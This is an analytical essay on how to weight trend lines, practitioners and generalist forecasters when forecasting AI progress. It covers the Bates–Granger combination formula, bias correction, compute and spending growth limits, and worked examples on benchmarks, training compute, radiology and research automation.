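A reader with several forecasts of the same thing doesn't have to pick one. In 1969 the economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to average two forecasts so that the result has the smallest possible typical error. Their formula needs the usual size of each source's errors, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the correlation between those errors, $r$. The correlation is 0 if the two sources' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the mistakes always rise and fall together. The first source's share of the weight is:

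$$w_1=\frac{s_2^2-r\,s_1s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2-2r\,s_1s_2}$$

The second source gets the rest.

Suppose the second source's errors are typically twice as large as the first's, so $s_1$ is 1 and $s_2$ is 2. If the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the first source gets (4 − 0.4)/(5 − 0.8), or 86%, of the weight, and the second still gets 14%.

| Correlation | Weight on the better source | Weight on the worse source | Typical error of the average |
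|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 86% | 14% | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 133% | −33% | 0.89 |

The worse source's weight falls to zero when the correlation between the two sources' errors reaches $s_1/s_2$, which is 0.5 here. Full deference to the better source is therefore right only when the worse source's errors largely repeat the better one's. At higher correlations, the worse source exaggerates an error that both share, so the best average gives it negative weight. Few people know the correlation well enough to use a negative weight.

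Averaging helps more when the sources are about equally good. In Bates and Granger's example, which *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces, two forecasts of monthly airline traffic had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and averaging the forecasts lowered the error to 150.

For AI, nobody knows these inputs. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament have 38 settled questions in common, and a correlation estimated from that many is typically off by about 0.15. If the true value were 0.35, the estimate could easily come out at 0.2 or 0.5, a large enough gap to decide whether a source gets any weight. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting "forecast combination puzzle", in which plain averages often beat weights that should be better in theory. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites research that identified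 structural breaks as one cause, because a break can make weights fitted to earlier data wrong.

Equal weights can still do worse than the better source alone, as in the example above with a correlation of 0.2, where they give a typical error of 1.20. They are a sensible default when the sources have similar records, as the tournament's groups did, unless the reader has a reason to favor one source.

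### When every source errs in the same direction

The formula assumes that each source's errors average out to zero, but AI forecasts have often been too low. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts expected an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and its superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. Both forecasts were about half the probable figure in November. Any weighted average would fall between the two, so no choice of weights could have fixed the error. Their close agreement may even have made the forecasts look more reliable than they were.

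One remedy is to correct the average for its recent error. In the airline example, adding half of the previous month's error to each new forecast cut the average squared error from 150 to 103, though the example covers only one year of one series. A similar correction to forecasts of AI's test scores would now be small. In the survey for 2025, the median forecast was about seven points too low on average across the four benchmarks scored as percentages, so adding half of that error would raise a forecast by about three points.

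This correction works only if the bias persists. Forecasters who have just been surprised may already have corrected themselves, or overcorrected, as they may have done after the laboratory trial with beginners. The correction should also be based on errors in similar questions. The tournament's forecasters were too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about green hydrogen, so using the first error to correct the second forecast would have made it worse.

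### What makes a trend reliable

Extra years of data improve a forecast most when the series is very short. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, assuming independent shocks of the same size, a three-year forecast from 33 yearly changes has a typical error about 13% smaller than one from seven changes, and about a third smaller than one from two. For three-year forecasts, METR's seven-year record is therefore nearly as useful as solar's long one, provided METR keeps measuring the same thing. A benchmark only a few months old has no trend of its own.

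The choice of what to count also matters. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Both can be right, but a total can't grow faster than the additions to it for long, so the second figure is the better guide to the next few years. Atouife and Jenkins similarly think that, in cost forecasts, the structure of the model deserves as much scrutiny as the learning rate.

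A trend also deserves less weight as it nears its ceiling, when knowing more about the measure becomes useful. Forecasters who expected SWE-bench scores to level off soon were too pessimistic. Anyone who had checked which problems at least one model could solve would have seen how much room remained.

Structural breaks are harder to judge because they look like noise at first. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on it in November 2026, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. A couple of high scores may mean that progress has sped up, or just that two good models came out close together. A trend modeller can fit one line to all the data and another to the recent part, then give each some weight. Cotra did roughly this for time horizons in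 January, and the resulting forecast was closer to the outcome than the long-run line, though the recent line was closer still.

### How long can computing power and spending keep growing?

A trend lasts only as long as whatever drives it. Much of AI's progress has come from computing power, and the leading companies have increased theirs faster than the rest of the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's growth at about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

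That gap can't last. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and their computing power quadruples every year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80% of the total within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only about as fast as the world's total.

For the quadrupling to continue after that, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even though chips keep improving. Spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Four doublings would take it to $16 trillion, about 15% of today's output. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

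Banks expect a slowdown sooner. 文 (2026), in *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*, a Chinese news report from late November, collects several forecasts.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast for AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | 2027 | Nearly doubles, to $1.4 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | 2027 | Rises 50% at the largest companies, to $1.2 trillion |
| Entext, a research company | 2027 | Growth slows to about 25% |
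| JPMorgan | Early 2028 | Quarterly spending grows slowly or hardly at all |
| Morgan Stanley | 2028 | Growth at cloud companies drops to 12% |
| Capital Economics | 2028 | Falls by about 10% |

The forecasts for 2027 differ a lot, but all three for 2028 show a sharp slowdown. *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*, from the investment company Apollo, gives a consensus forecast in which the largest cloud companies' spending doubles between 2026 and 2030. That is growth of about 19% a year, down from about 70% recently.

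Lenders' forecasts of AI spending deserve more trust for 2027 than for later years. Banks arrange the loans, and companies raise much of the money a year or more before they use it, so lenders can see part of next year's spending in advance. For later years, they rely on judgement. Commercial analysts also expected solar construction to level off after 2019, but it grew several times larger.

Time, as well as money, limits how fast computing can grow, because larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing adds a year of preparation, and calculates that a cluster due around 2030 on the current trend would arrive around 2035. Developers also used to lengthen their training runs by 26% to 50% a year. Many runs now take more than 100 days, and Epoch AI expects growth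 of only 10% to 20% a year through 2030, because companies don't want to wait that long to try new ideas.

The forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* forecasts 2 gigawatts for the largest training systems in 2028, whereas the trend from 2022 to 2026 would give 5.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic, arguing that growth in computing, investment and energy use can continue until 2030. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research as the most likely reasons these trends might change. This argument mostly shows that companies could build the capacity, not that anyone will pay for it.

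A slowdown in spending would not stop progress abruptly, because companies would keep using the chips they had already bought and each dollar would buy about 30% more computing every year. A trend that depends on computing power therefore deserves a good deal of trust through 2027, but much less from 2028, when growth could fall by half or more.

### What makes practitioners worth more weight

Geothermal power shows how local conditions can prevent a global trend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* covers all 514 plants built over seventy years, 206 of them with cost data. On average, costs rose by about 20% each time the world's capacity doubled, but in the United States they fell by about 18% each time national capacity doubled, though that estimate is very uncertain.

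The researchers could not explain the difference from the cost data, so they interviewed 51 specialists. Developers had used the best sites first. Every underground reservoir is different, and what a drilling crew learns at one is hard to apply at another. Regulations vary from place to place, and regions with an oil and gas industry already have people who can drill. The American industry had easier geology, lighter regulation and plenty of drillers.

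Hospitals face similar local obstacles when they adopt AI, and someone who works there can identify the step that is delaying the rest, just as chip engineers could identify the wires between transistors as a bottleneck.

Practitioners also know unpublished results. Anthropic's staff knew during 2026 how much computing they were using to train their models, but the public didn't learn until December that most of the Claude models released that year had used no more than $10^{26}$ calculations (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Such knowledge helps most with forecasts a few months ahead, because within a year the company has usually published the result or changed its plans.

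Practitioners get almost no feedback on long-range forecasts, so their experience should count for less the further ahead they are forecasting. Attachment to a technology can also bias their forecasts. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of forecasts about health technologies, cites an analysis of two large surveys from the 1990s, one German and one Austrian. Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about a technology tended to be more optimistic than those who rated themselves somewhat lower. Their optimism may have come from knowing more about the technology or from being more attached to it.

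A group of practitioners who share a motive also deserves less weight than the same number of independent forecasters. If ten company founders are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average forecast is only as accurate as that of about 1.8 independent forecasters. Averaging also doesn't remove any bias that all ten share.

### Four questions about AI

The table applies these features to four questions. The weights are judgements. Because nobody can measure the inputs to Bates and Granger's formula, each set of weights is roughly halfway between equal thirds and weights based on the features alone.

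| Question | Trend line | Practitioners | Skilled generalists | Which practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's best score on a new benchmark | 25% | 50% | 25% | AI researchers |
| Size of the largest training run in 2029 | 35% | 50% | 15% | Chipmakers, data-centre builders and their lenders |
| Share of scans read without a radiologist in 2030 | 15% | 70% | 15% | Radiologists, hospital managers, insurers and regulators |
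| Year when AI research is automated | 33% | 33% | 33% | AI researchers |

A new benchmark has no history, so the trend line has to come from older benchmarks, for example from how much scores on similar tests rose in their first year. AI researchers get half the weight because they may know about unpublished results and the forecast is only a year ahead. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the AI results that actually occurred about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. The researchers should write down probabilities, since their casual remarks have seemed less accurate.

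Suppose the best AI score on a test is 10%, and the forecasts for a year from now are 45% from researchers, 60% from trends on older benchmarks, and 35% from generalists. Their weighted average is about 46%, or 49% after adding three points because recent forecasts have been too low. After four or five new records on the test, its own trend line should get about half the weight. If scores pass 80%, the most useful person is whoever has checked how many questions have errors in the answer key.

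Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, citing New York Times figures, that OpenAI used nearly $10^{27}$ calculations to train GPT-6 Astra. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year, it will be 64 times as large in 2029 as in 2026.

The lenders' forecasts lead to a much lower figure. Suppose the world's computing triples in 2026, as it did in 2025, and spending then rises by 80% in 2027, by 10% in 2028, and not at all in 2029. If a dollar also buys 30% more computing each year, the world's computing will grow almost eightfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2029. The largest run will grow about as much if it uses the same share of that computing.

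That share could rise, because the leading companies are taking more of the world's chips and may train for somewhat longer. But it could also fall. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI's output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which gives companies a strong reason to use their chips for paying customers. Anthropic's figures also suggest that a company can build competitive models with a tenth of the computing that GPT-6 Astra used.

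Generalists don't seem to have forecast this quantity. Without them, the weights become roughly 40% for the trend and 60% for the lenders. Growth rates multiply, so the average should use logarithms:

$$64^{0.4}\times 8^{0.6}\approx 18$$

This gives a run of a little under $2\times10^{28}$ calculations. The trend should get most of the weight if companies are still raising their orders by 70% or more in early 2028, and very little if one of the largest buyers cancels projects it has already financed.

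**Scans without a radiologist.** The answer depends so much on local bottlenecks that a reader going by the features alone might defer to practitioners completely. Test scores are a poor guide to those bottlenecks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation sets for its employees, although two of the six top its index of benchmark results.

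Forecasters should consult other practitioners besides radiologists, because radiologists' incomes depend on the answer. Regulators decide whether a scan needs a doctor's signature, insurers decide whether to pay for an unsigned scan, and hospital managers know how long new systems take to install. AI developers can help judge accuracy, but their predictions of when AI will be widely used deserve little weight.

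The question's wording could matter more than the weight given to each source. The share of scans read by AI alone could rise quickly once regulators let AI clear the normal scans and leave the rest to radiologists, but it will stay near zero, however good the software is, if a radiologist must still glance at each result. The forecast should rise at once if regulators approve AI-only reading for one common type of scan and a large insurer pays for it. After two years of published counts, a trend line could get more than half the weight.

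The sources deserve equal weight on the question of when AI research will be automated, because none of them has a track record on it. AI researchers get little feedback and often have a stake in the answer, while generalists have been slow to accept how fast AI is improving. The trend could also change in either direction, since slower growth in computing would delay automation and AI that speeds up research would bring it forward.

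Averaging probabilities works better than averaging years. If one source forecasts 2028 and another 2050, the average is 2039, a year that neither may think especially likely, and a forecast of "never" can't be averaged at all. If three sources instead give a 60%, 35% and 10% chance of automation by the end of 2030, the average is 35%, which a reader can use for planning.

New evidence should arrive soon. The longest 50% time horizon was about 40 hours in November 2026, and a working month is about 170 hours. AI would reach a month-long horizon in mid-2027 at the recent rate of doubling, or in early 2028 at the slower long-run rate. Reaching it would be only a first check, because METR's tasks are better defined than real research. If AI can also complete open-ended research projects lasting a month by early 2028, the trend should get half the weight. That result would settle part of the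 dispute between experts and superforecasters in METR's pilot.

### Letting each source do part of the work

Weights combine finished forecasts, but people can also combine their knowledge at an earlier stage.

The tournament's organisers pooled everyone's forecasts by simply taking the median, which improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If participants' scores followed a bell curve, an improvement of that size would move a typical forecaster from the middle of the group to ahead of 84% of it. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the gain from pooling was more than half as large as the gap between the public and the median participant.

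Since even the median forecast didn't beat the trend line, a reader may want to use both. It is better to average the trend with the median of the people's forecasts than to add it to the pool as one more forecast, because one extra answer among 169 hardly moves a median.

Technical experts can also forecast together with people who study a technology's adoption and the policies that affect it. In 2021, researchers proposed a hybrid form of expert elicitation in which the two groups pass judgements back and forth. In a pilot, forecasters briefed on policy, economics and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. Experts' ranges for technology are usually too narrow, so this is probably an improvement, although a wider range can still have a poor central estimate. The method would suit the radiology question, because developers know little about insurance and hospital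 managers know little about the next model.

Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen (2024), in *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture*, ask experts to rate how complex each component is and how much builders have to adapt it to each site, rather than to predict what a machine will cost. The researchers then look up how fast costs fell for mature technologies with similar ratings and apply those rates to the new one.

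Sievert and colleagues tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, whose costs they already knew. The projected ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83% to 100%. That is encouraging, but the test covered only three technologies, wide ranges make overlap easier, and anyone rating solar panels today knows that they became cheap.

The geothermal researchers used the same approach for two new designs, one that fractures hot rock to let water through and one that circulates fluid in sealed wells. Eleven specialists rated these designs and existing plants from 1 to 6, and the researchers converted the ratings to a range from 1 to 3.

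| | Complexity | Need to adapt to each site |
|---|---|---|
| Existing geothermal plants | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Fractured rock | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Sealed wells | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The new designs are more complex than existing plants and need about as much adaptation, or slightly less, so the researchers doubt that costs will fall quickly worldwide. Specialists the IEA consulted had projected falls of up to 80% by 2035. The two groups of specialists may know much the same things, but the IEA asked its group to estimate costs, while the researchers asked theirs about the design.

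A forecaster could ask radiologists how much each hospital has to adapt a new AI system, then estimate the speed of adoption from how quickly hospitals adopted earlier technology. This method would first need its own test on adoption, which may follow different rules from costs.

### Were the features chosen to fit the answers?

A sceptic could object that anyone can draw up such a list once they know which sources forecast better. Seven features, each present or absent, can describe 128 kinds of question, but these seven were chosen using only about a dozen cases. With so many combinations and so few cases, it is easy to find a feature that explains each result.

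Genome sequencing shows that the features in the list can conflict. By October 2007 the cost of sequencing had fallen steadily for six years, which favoured the trend line, but early versions of better machines already existed, which favoured the geneticists. The geneticists were right. However, the list has no rule that unpublished or little-known results should outweigh a steady series, so a reader in 2007 could have used it to justify either choice.

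These features are also a poor guide in some cases. Programmers get daily feedback on their work, and METR asked them only about tasks they were about to do, so the features would have favoured their forecasts. Their forecasts were the closest of the three groups', but they predicted that AI would speed them up when it actually slowed them down. For time horizons, the features favoured the trend line, which helped only readers who picked the recent trend.

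But only some of the features depend on these cases. The effect of a short series follows from the mathematics of a random walk, and Farmer and Lafond checked it on 53 technologies. Psychologists established the importance of feedback by studying nurses, auditors and traders. The evidence on local bottlenecks and unpublished results is weaker, because it comes from a few stories, and people remember the insiders who turned out to be right.

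A fair test would set the weights before the outcomes are known and compare them with weights of one third each. The tournament's next group of questions comes due in 2030. They include the cost of green hydrogen, the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air, American spending on computing research, and the share of people in work or looking for it. The participants' answers have been on record since 2022, so someone could set each source's weight for each question now. If those weights don't beat equal weights over several dozen questions, the features give no reason to depart from the plain average.
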